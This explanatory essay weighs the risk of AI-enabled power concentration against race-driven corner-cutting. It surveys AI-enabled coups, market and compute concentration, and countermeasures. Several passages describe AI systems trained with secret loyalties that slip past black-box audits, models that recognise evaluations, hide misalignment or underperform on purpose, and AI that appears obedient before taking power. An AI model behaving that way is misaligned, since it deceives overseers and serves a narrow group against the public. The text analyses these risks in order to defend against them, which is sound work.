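# Whether power concentration or race-driven corner-cutting is the greater danger from frontier AI development

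## The two dangers and what it means to compare them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the few developers that build them. Two fears recur in the debate over where that work leads. One is power concentration, in which AI gives a person or small group power over others that no law, rival or public can check. The other is race-driven corner-cutting, in which developers skip safety work because they fear falling behind, and a dangerous system then escapes human control or reaches people who misuse it. Policy has trouble addressing both because the obvious remedy for one tends to worsen the other. Keeping AI with a few careful developers removes the need to hurry but gives them a great deal of power. No single developer dominates if many have AI, but they all have reason to rush.

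In a post on X on 14 September 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described his two worst fears about AI, which were that humans would lose control of it and that it would concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). He wanted a "narrow middle path" between them. NDTV's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Shares 2 Ways AI Progress Could Go Very Badly* quotes a companion post, in which he wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should "justify recklessness". Altman is an interested party, since OpenAI is one of the few companies that could end up with such concentrated power. He has also said, on a podcast reported by TechRadar in *'We can't get it back'*, that the world is better off with several competing AI efforts. Such competition would guard against domination by one company, but it would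 also keep the race going.

### What the terms mean

Here, a race is a contest in which each developer or state gains by being first and loses by being late. A race may lead to corner-cutting, in which a developer omits, shortens or weakens a safety measure that it would have taken if no rival had been close. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting loss of control from public information, lists the forms that worry safety researchers: companies quietly raise the level of risk at which protections start, release models without publishing safety evaluations, or switch off safeguards between one model generation and the next. These count as corner-cutting only if the developer would have acted differently without a close rival. Dropping a test to ship before a competitor is corner-cutting, for example, but dropping it because it proved useless is not. Outsiders can rarely see what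 the developer would otherwise have done.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes leaders of those companies admitting this. A bad enough alignment failure could lead to an AI takeover, which the philosopher Adam Bales describes as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. In a human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to gain decisive power over everyone else. "Loss of control" is a broader term than AI takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for any scenario in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) also finds the term in the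 European Union's AI Act, California's SB-53 and China's AI safety framework.

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways a takeover could disempower people. Domination is when someone holds illegitimate power over others, incapacitation is when people can no longer build a decent life, and disenfranchisement is when humanity as a species loses its influence over the course of civilisation. A human dictator with obedient AI could dominate and incapacitate nearly everybody, but by Bales's definition would not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still be deciding. A large part of the dispute over whether a human or an AI takeover would be worse is about whether human control would be any better for the people being ruled.

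### Where the two fears come from

Much of the vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that a machine intelligence surpassing human brains could become extremely powerful and possibly escape human control. The term "decisive strategic advantage" also comes from the book and means a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The holder could be a machine or a group of people with an obedient machine.

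Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, described a separate problem for each possibility. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever holds such systems to use them for the common good. He also called a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top a "singleton", and noted that it could carry out the wishes of many people or of a narrow clique. A single authority at the top therefore counts as power concentration, in the sense used here, only when nobody can check it.

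In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned the split into a question of strategy by describing a "caution" frame and a "competition" frame. In the caution frame, many of the worst outcomes come from building transformative AI too fast or too recklessly. Karnofsky ranked the possibilities from worst to best: misaligned AI that pursues its own objectives; a scramble in which countries or coalitions with very advanced technology try to outpace each other or go to war; negotiated limits; and a long pause for reflection before anyone does anything irreversible. In the competition frame, what matters is who builds transformative AI first, for example whether the leading government is authoritarian or likely to use the technology to entrench one group.

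The two frames lead to contradictory advice. People in the competition frame often want to speed up their preferred country or company and take a hard line abroad, while people in the caution frame want less haste and more cooperation. Karnofsky expected the competition frame to get too much weight, because helping the good side win is more exciting than avoiding a shared mistake, but he took both frames seriously and did not claim to know which mattered more. He thought this depended heavily on how hard alignment is. He cited an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future ranged from under 5% to over 95%.

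Karnofsky's competition and caution frames correspond only roughly to the two dangers. The competition frame is based on the fear that the wrong people will gain power, and its remedy is to help better people win, which still leaves someone with enormous power. Permanent dictatorship appears in the caution frame, as one way the scramble between coalitions could end. Someone who distrusts any unchecked ruler, however well-meaning, does not quite fit either frame.

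### A cause set against an outcome

Power concentration is an outcome, while corner-cutting is something developers do that can lead to several outcomes, including AI takeover, serious accidents and misuse. Anyone who compares the two directly has to assume an outcome for corner-cutting, and the answer depends on that assumption. One person might compare human extinction caused by corner-cutting with a rich monopoly, while another compares a faulty product with a permanent world dictatorship. They would reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed about AI. Altman's post at least compared two outcomes, loss of control and concentrated power, and treated competitive pressure as something that could push developers towards the first.

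A fair comparison should also count only the risk that the race adds. Careful development could still end in an AI takeover, because alignment is unsolved and careful people make mistakes. Let *R* be the chance of disaster when rivals are close, and *C* the chance when developers take every measure they would have taken without rivals. The danger from corner-cutting is then *R* − *C*. For example, with invented figures of 20% for *R* and 15% for *C*, racing accounts for five percentage points, and blaming it for all 20 would overstate its effect fourfold. The difference is small if alignment turns out to be easy, since both numbers are then close to zero, or if no amount of care would be enough, since both are then close to one. Corner-cutting adds the most risk between these extremes, when extra care could prevent a disaster.

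Power concentration needs the same treatment. Dictatorships and monopolies are much older than AI, so only the part that AI adds should count.

*C* is complicated because the pressure to race could be removed in different ways. The leader might have no close rival, which would give it the comfortable lead a would-be dictator needs. Or rivals might agree to slow down together, which need not put any of them far ahead. Both routes might reduce the risk of an accident or an AI takeover equally but still differ greatly in the risk of a human takeover.

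### Four senses of "greater"

Once the outcomes match, "greater" can still mean likelier, worse, harder to reverse, or more deserving of the next unit of effort.

The more likely danger may be the less severe one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, and notes that experts disagree about both. Someone can accept that oligarchy is much more likely than extinction and still fear extinction more. The natural way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them to get expected harm, but this requires a common scale for extinction and tyranny, and people do not share one.

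Some definitions make the two dangers equally irreversible, whatever the evidence. The safety report defines loss of control as extremely costly or impossible to undo. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) limits the term to cases that meet three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the actor or group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Both definitions describe lock-in, a state of affairs that is permanent or nearly so. Comparing milder versions of the two dangers is more informative. A company can withdraw a rushed model that misbehaves, provided the model has not spread or done lasting harm. Voters and courts can rein in a group that has gained too much power if elections and courts still work. Judging which remedy is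 more likely to fail requires evidence.

Which danger is greater is a separate question from which one more people should work on. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours compares problems by their scale, by how few people work on them, and by how solvable they look. Its profile *Extreme power concentration* still ranks AI takeover first, but counts AI-enabled power concentration among the most pressing problems, partly because only a few dozen people work on it. Even so, the profile advises most readers to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, since badly executed plans could backfire. The next researcher might therefore do more good working on the smaller danger, especially if nobody is sure what to do about the larger one.

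### Who ends up with the power, and how

Rose Hadshar's *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* describes power concentration along two axes. The first is who ends up with the power, ranging from humans to AI systems. The second is how the power becomes concentrated, ranging from deliberate power-seeking to drift, where power collects somewhere without anyone planning it. The table applies her axes to four illustrative cases.

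| | Humans end up with the power | AI systems end up with the power |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate seizure** | A faction uses military AI to stage a coup | A misaligned system seizes power against human wishes |
| **Drift** | Automation makes a few owners so rich that governments come to depend on them | People hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back |

Hadshar's vertical axis represents whether some actor is consciously trying to bring the concentration about, not how quickly it happens. A cabal of politicians with a ten-year plan for dictatorship belongs near the top. If extremely persuasive AI happened to arrive before any defences against it, and competing companies all released it, the resulting concentration would belong near the bottom, even if it took only months. She treats both axes as spectra and expects most real cases to mix seizure with drift. She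 does not find it obvious that concentrated human power is better than concentrated AI power.

Corner-cutting has no cell of its own because it could lead to outcomes in several. A rushed system could seize power, hasty deployment could speed up the drift of power towards AI, and a company that skips security work could give a faction the means for a coup. Some outcomes fit no cell. An engineered pandemic might kill millions and leave nobody in charge, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly notes that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Hadshar raises another exception, which is that a great many AI systems might hold power after an AI takeover. Power would then have shifted away from humans without becoming concentrated.

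### Three hard cases

Suppose a company wins the AI market lawfully, by selling a better product. It has no close rivals, which satisfies part of the definition of power concentration, but courts, legislatures and customers can still restrain it. By Stead and Hobbs's conditions, it has acquired power but has not yet disempowered the majority or entrenched itself. It could do both without breaking a law. 80,000 Hours points out that governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes, and that this reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. In the profile's fictional scenario, a president proposes to block a merger between two AI giants, economic models predict collapse, and the proposal quietly goes no further. A better test than legality is whether a regulator could order the company's break-up and expect it to obey.

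Suppose a government takes over a laboratory to make it safer. If the laboratory had been rushing to beat domestic competitors, and the state takes them over too, much of the corner-cutting may stop, though foreign rivals can keep the pressure on. But the takeover also gives advanced AI to a government that already controls an army, a police force and a tax authority. Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them, and that loyal AI systems could make those people unnecessary. The government's good motive doesn't affect whether this is power concentration. The takeover lies towards the deliberate end of Hadshar's map, because somebody is gathering power on purpose. The important question is who can overrule the new owner. A government that answers to a legislature with its own technical staff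 and a court that can see classified work is a different case from one where a secret council reports to one person.

The last case is a system whose developer cut corners to finish it quickly but which, by luck, obeys its owner perfectly, so no AI takeover follows. In Bostrom's terms, the control problem is solved but the political problem is not. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from this situation, in which AI that reliably does what its operators want gives them immense power as it replaces the people they used to need. If the owner then seizes the state, the event would count as a racing disaster in a tally by cause and as a human takeover in a tally by outcome, so adding the two tallies together would count it twice.

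## How a small group could gain unchecked power through AI

Every ruler so far has depended on other people. A dictator needs soldiers who will fire, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Advanced AI could do their jobs. Whoever directed it could take power without anyone else's agreement, perhaps before courts, voters or rival governments realised what was happening. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, sets out this argument in detail. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power that AI makes possible or much easier.

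### The premises

The best-supported premise is that rulers need other people's cooperation. There were more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely see even an attempt. Forethought attributes their rarity in democracies to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Other large undertakings also need willing people: 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argues that repression in existing dictatorships is limited because humans have to carry it out, and there are limits to what many of them will do.

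The next premise is that AI could replace these people. Forethought means AI that beats top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and can also control robots. In April 2025 it described this as far beyond existing systems. It estimated that if such AI needed about as much computation as a human brain, a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies around the clock by 2030. Physical work is harder to automate. Running a humanoid robot costs roughly $18 an hour, which might fall below $1 with mass production, but robots would first have to get much better. A plotter would not need to replace everyone, though. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out of the way.

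The AI would not necessarily obey one person. Forethought expects pressure for AI systems to follow the law and ethical norms as well as their bosses' orders, especially in armies and governments. Machines that reliably refused illegal orders might even be a stronger check than human soldiers. The argument therefore depends on a few people finding a way around these safeguards. They could make AI openly loyal to an institution's leaders, make it secretly loyal to themselves, or keep the most powerful AI for their own use.

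The group would also need AI that does what they want. Forethought thinks the danger exists even if alignment fails, since someone could stage a coup with AI that only seems obedient and then lose power to it. But 80,000 Hours points out that a plotter who suspected this might not attempt a coup.

The last premise, that existing checks would react too slowly, depends most on forecasts of how fast AI will progress. It is easier to judge in a particular case, such as the company discussed below.

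### AI loyal to an institution's leaders

A head of state is in the best position to get AI that obeys one person, because the office often includes formal command of the armed forces. Senior officers could try to do the same with the military systems under them, and company heads could try it with the AI that replaces their staff. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey the commander-in-chief. The designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances.

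AI that is openly loyal to a leader can produce a coup only if it has already replaced enough soldiers or officials to matter, it puts the leader above the law when the two conflict, and the courts and legislature have let this happen. The obvious objection is that they would not let it happen, because open loyalty is hard to hide from the people who write the contracts and test the systems, so legislators, judges and journalists can fight it before the systems are deployed. Forethought replies that scrutiny weakens in a crisis, when a badly tested weapon can look like the lesser evil. In another of its scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with loyal AI, officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it. This seems plausible where courts already defer to the executive, but much less so where they regularly rule against it.

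A leader could also gain much of this power without robots. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could watch far more people and prosecute its opponents for offences it ignores in everyone else. If AI loyal to the leader also replaced the staff of an electoral commission, no official would be left to refuse or report an improper order.

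### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to benefit from one, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might too. In its main scenario, AI systems have replaced a company's researchers, and the chief executive tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation then makes its successors loyal to him as well. Eventually some of these systems run military equipment, and no army officer knows about the plot, even though the army has tested everything it bought.

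The chief executive's plan works only if few people are watching the development process, the AI systems' loyalty carries over from one generation to the next, tests fail to detect it, and the army relies on the compromised systems.

According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The transcripts people read make up about 0.0001% of all agent activity, or less. People still set the overall direction and make the most important decisions, so a chief executive could not yet count on using AI to seize power without anyone noticing.

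The evidence on testing is more worrying. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied models with a planted loyalty to one politician. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed it, while checks of the training data worked better. But a loyalty that appears only under narrow conditions is far simpler than one that could support a coup. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme for someone across many situations without a trigger. They judged that AI still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but that may soon change. By November 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* was reporting that models increasingly recognise evaluations and are getting better at hiding misalignment. A secretly loyal system would need both skills.

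A model can also favour one person without anyone planning it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Most users would have had no reason to suspect this, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

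A small group might not need loyal AI inside the army or government if it alone had AI that was good enough at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Company executives, senior officials and the few officers with clearance for the strongest cyber tools are the most likely to have such AI. They could gain power this way only if their AI were far better than everyone else's and very few people had access to it.

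Sensible precautions could help create such a gap. If a model can design weapons, a company has good reason not to sell it and to deny most staff access. Forethought worries that chief executives could exempt themselves from these restrictions, perhaps by saying that unmonitored access makes them more productive, and that heads of state could demand access on national security grounds. Employees who need powerful models for their research could lose access once AI does that research.

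The group could use its advantage to seize power without building weapons. Coups often succeed because they look certain to succeed, which discourages opposition. In one scenario, most of an army's personnel take advice from the same AI system. A few plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over, so hardly anyone resists.

A small group would find it harder to seize power if several companies had models of similar strength, because their systems could monitor one another and an army could buy from more than one of them. Forethought accepts that the risk is much higher with a single frontier project. 80,000 Hours adds that the number of frontier companies could grow if progress depended less on expensive training and more on the computing power used to run models. Competition offers little protection against a head of state, who may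 be able to demand access from every company in the country.

Exclusive access would also make loyal AI easier to get. A president with an exclusive AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. A chief executive with the best research AI could hide a system's loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

### One company, step by step

A company could build a model that is better than any rival's and decide not to release it. Companies already use models internally for months before selling them, and they largely decide for themselves what to disclose about this use.

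The company then sets the model to work on AI research. This has also begun at Anthropic, where AI led 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Amdahl's law explains the incentive to go further. If people still do a share *h* of the work at their old pace, the whole process can run at most 1/*h* times as fast as before, however quick the AI is. The limit is ten times if people do a tenth of the work, and twenty times if they do a twentieth. Removing the last human steps therefore brings the largest gains, but it also removes the people who might object or warn somebody outside the company.

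Once the leading developer automates its research, its lead starts to grow. Suppose the nearest rival is three months behind and automated research makes progress twelve times faster. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made three years' worth of progress at the old speed. The rival can then speed up too and stay three months behind, but three months now means a much bigger difference in ability.

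The conclusion depends on takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and the twelvefold figure is only an illustration. If automation merely doubled the pace of research, the same head start would equal six months of ordinary progress, probably too little to overpower anyone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites hypotheses that full automation would fit several years of progress into one. 80,000 Hours accepts that the feedback from AI improving AI might be weak or soon fade, in which case rivals could catch up.

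The company would need more than better models to gain military power. In Forethought's scenario, it uses its lead to automate other kinds of work, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, it still looks like an unusually successful manufacturer. The chief executive then orders the robots to make swarms of tiny drones, which attack key military and government officials.

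A state would have many chances to step in before then. Data centres and factories are large and easy to find. They need electricity, and chips that other companies make, so a government could cut the power, stop the shipments or send the police. Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. He is writing about China, but a company that cannot get more chips has the same problem. He also notes that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and that much of what they would need to do would be illegal or "exceedingly suspicious". The argument therefore has a gap, because the company's owner still needs the consent of suppliers and grid operators until the company can make its own chips and electricity.

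But the government has to know what is going on and be willing to act. A secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it. Even a government that knows may hesitate, because it may depend on the company for tax revenue or for defence against attackers who have AI, and it may fear that stopping the leading company would let another country take the lead.

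Openly outbuilding its own government looks like one of the less likely ways for a company to stage a coup, because the company would have to run a huge industrial project in view of a state that can cut off its electricity. A company whose AI already runs much of the army's equipment would have a shorter route. Government intervention might not keep power spread out, because officials who seized the company would get its AI, and the head of state could then be as able to seize power as the chief executive had been.

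A successful coup would give the winner control of only one country. 80,000 Hours points out that no single institution makes all the important decisions in the world. Forethought thinks a coup in the country with the best AI could still lead to control over the rest of the world, but only if rapid progress had put that country far ahead.

### Slower routes

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. As AI takes over more work, income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, and governments may come to depend on AI companies for revenue. Elections might continue, but 80,000 Hours suggests that change could come too fast for them to have much influence.

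In the extreme case, a company or country outgrows the rest of the world combined. Suppose a company starts with 1% of world output, more than any company earns now, and doubles its output every year while everyone else's grows by 3%. It would account for half of world output after about seven years and 99% after about fourteen. The growth rates are made up, but at that pace the company would have to protect its monopoly for years while competitors, courts and tax authorities all had reason to attack it. 80,000 Hours calls the economic routes to power quite speculative. In one, the leader in AI claims resources in space before anyone else can get there.

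All of this would be harder to stop if the public were less able to understand events. Companies and governments may hide what their AI can do, and events may move too fast for people without the best AI to follow. The AI advisers that people use to make sense of the news may favour the companies that built them. In the fictional merger that 80,000 Hours describes, citizens ask their AI advisers about it, and advisers built by the merging companies persuade them that it serves the national interest. Careless training could produce this kind of bias without anyone planning it. Deliberate campaigns could go further, for example by offering each member of Congress money and superhuman help with re-election.

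Amodei worries about AI agents that get to know a person over years and use this to shape all of that person's opinions. 80,000 Hours is unsure how much better than people AI will become at persuasion, and thinks that epistemic interference would probably not be enough on its own to concentrate power. The main danger is that it would weaken the other checks, since voters and journalists cannot resist a concentration of power they do not notice. AI might also help them notice, by making governments more transparent or helping people coordinate.

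### Who might do it

Amodei ranks the groups that might seize power through AI by how much they worry him. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second. They have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might bypass these safeguards. Undemocratic countries with large data centres come third. They could seize the machines and run frontier models on them, even if they cannot develop such models themselves. AI companies come fourth. They train the models, know best how to use them, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day.

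Amodei finds it "somewhat awkward" to include companies like his own on his list. Fortune (2026) quotes him as "somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, which he said had happened almost by accident. He also has a stake in the ranking, because he wants to stop chip sales to China and arm democracies with AI, and Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. Still, he puts those customers second on the list. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that one person or a few people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

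Forethought gives company heads a larger role than Amodei does, partly because it asks who could seize a state they do not yet control, while Amodei looks for those who already have political power or a history of repression. If governments can shut down a company that threatens them, Amodei is right to put governments first. Company heads would rank higher if it became easy for them to hide a loyalty to themselves in AI that armies then bought.

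Davidson does not think anyone at the leading AI companies is explicitly planning a coup today, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Forethought worries about opportunists who would never set out to seize power but might take it if they found they could.

Competition between countries would not remove the danger. Amodei describes a world in which several autocracies have powerful AI and none can conquer the others, but each can repress its own people, who have no such AI to defend themselves. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter a country with far better AI. Such a country might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, or it might take over other countries through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense.

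### Countermeasures

Public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation might deal with an AI system that openly serves one leader. But *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that people design secret loyalties to escape that kind of oversight, so defenders also need technical tools.

The main tool is an audit for hidden objectives. Forethought wants independent auditors to see the model's internals, its training data and ideally the code and logs behind it. Lamerton and Roger's results support letting auditors do more than question the model. Companies could also record a digital fingerprint of a finished model and keep copies in several places, so that later tampering would show. Different teams could control different stages of development. These safeguards have to work even against the company's own chief executive, who can normally overrule the security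 staff. If one company is far ahead, only its own AI may be good enough to audit its models, and that AI may be compromised too.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend several layers of defence: secure infrastructure, checks on training data, audits of models, and monitoring of deployed systems on the assumption that some are compromised. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will get the work funded. They want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test companies' security and specialist firms try to poison frontier models.

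Forethought also proposes rules, which it matches to the different routes to a coup:

| Route | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Military AI obeys one leader | No single person may control enough systems for a coup |
| Military AI has a secret loyalty | Armies use AI from several independent companies, and models refuse to help insert loyalties |
| Someone hacks military AI | Defenders get strong cyber AI first and use it to secure critical systems |
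| Someone builds weapons in secret | AI weapons development needs substantial government oversight |
| A leader gradually removes checks | Government AI may not serve partisan interests |

Giving several institutions access to the strongest AI would make it harder for one group to get far ahead, but wider access can also help terrorists and hostile states. Forethought therefore proposes wide access to AI that is good at strategy, but restricted access to military AI, with several government bodies overseeing it. Employees and auditors would get access to AI that is good at AI research, so that no small group could give an AI a loyalty too sophisticated for others to find. A stricter rule would make companies sell any model they use internally. That would close the gap between a company and its customers, but also put dangerous abilities on the market sooner.

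Developers can also train models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. The simplest rule is that AI should follow the law, but in a constitutional crisis people disagree about what the law is. Forethought considers three ways for a model to decide, each with a weakness. If the model follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people gain enormous power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it interprets the rules itself, someone may find a loophole. Forethought's most confident recommendation is to test models and their rules against a very large number of unusual cases before anyone relies on them. Researchers also need exceptions to these refusals, because studying how to detect secret loyalties may require creating models that have them.

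A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought still expects them to help, since a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract on its own, and an opportunist may never try without an easy opening. 80,000 Hours is more worried about side effects. Publicity could give ambitious people ideas, or lead each side to try to seize power before the other does. Stronger government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a chief executive to stage a coup, but could make it easier for government officials to do so.

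## How concentrated AI power is today

"Concentrated AI power" can mean that a few companies have most of the customers and computing hardware, that one developer has much better models than anyone else, or that somebody holds power that no court, government or rival could take away. Each can exist without the others. A company could sell half the world's AI and still obey the courts, and a secretive lab could have the best model but no customers. Revenue and chip purchases are evidence of market concentration, while test scores are evidence of a lead in capability. The best evidence of power that nobody can take away would be a failed attempt to stop the company or official holding it.

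### The companies at the frontier

The number of frontier developers depends on how one defines the frontier. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate and doubts that the others will catch up. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American leaders and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers five American developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

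The AI market is concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI alone has around a billion users. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that power had become concentrated "almost by accident". He also saw "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading companies that may soon drive much of the economy, Gupta reported for the news site Mint. Such a concentration would count as drift on Hadshar's map, though people who gain power by accident may still want to keep it.

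Companies can also lose their position quickly. Fortune reported that when the Beijing start-up Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, shares in one of its Chinese competitors fell 40% in two days. Some customers have alternatives to the American leaders. The coding company Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download and modify. Cursor's model costs much less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

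### Leads of a few months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. Among models on general release in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159, and the best models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta scored about 157, 156 and 155. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August, so the top score was rising by roughly one point a month. At that rate, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were about three months behind OpenAI, and Meta about four. The margins of error overlap, so even the order is uncertain. By November, the top two models on the index were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

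The gap to China is larger. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government agency, judged in spring 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The model looked roughly level with American ones on tests that DeepSeek chose, but it did worse on some of the tests that CAISI had picked before seeing any results. In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

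It is less clear whether the gap is growing. CAISI thought so in the spring, but The Decoder points out that the agency probably has its own political agenda and that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 points on the same independent index and the best Chinese model 47, and suggested that the gap could reach nine months. Part of the difference comes from new scoring, because the index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

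China's position also depends on copying. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data lost this way by 90–99%. If the defences hold, the gap could widen considerably, but ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to American models, and coding work reveals a lot even when a company hides its model's reasoning. Companies have good reasons to protect their models from copying, but doing so also removes one of the ways power spreads.

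### Unreleased models

These comparisons all leave out the models that companies use internally before release. Chinese developers tend to hold models back for less time than Anthropic and OpenAI do, so a ChinaTalk article adds about two months to the American lead. That figure is the writer's personal estimate, and nobody outside the companies can measure the difference well.

Companies occasionally reveal what an unreleased model has done. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They named no algorithms and said that there was no immediate threat to the public.

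The announcement is evidence that a company can have important AI abilities before the public hears of them. But two rivals made the same kind of discovery separately, so neither seems to have been far ahead of the other in this field, even counting their private models. A plotter at either company would have faced a competitor with similar AI.

### Who owns the computers

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each of the five American developers was using at the end of 2025. It measures this power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

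| Developer | Median estimate (millions of H100s) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

By the median figures, OpenAI used 28% of the five companies' total, and Google DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI. A great deal of AI computing power is outside the top developers, according to Epoch AI, although those developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

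Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. SpaceX also rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so these rivals depend on each other to some extent. A cloud company could in principle cut off a customer that was planning something illegal. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory do not face this check, since their parent companies own the machines. Cloud companies are an imperfect check, though, because they are also few in number and profit from their customers' success.

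The cost of building frontier AI is rising fast. The largest data-centre owners spent $156.1 billion on capital investments in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which projects $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A newcomer without similar funding would struggle to build a frontier model.

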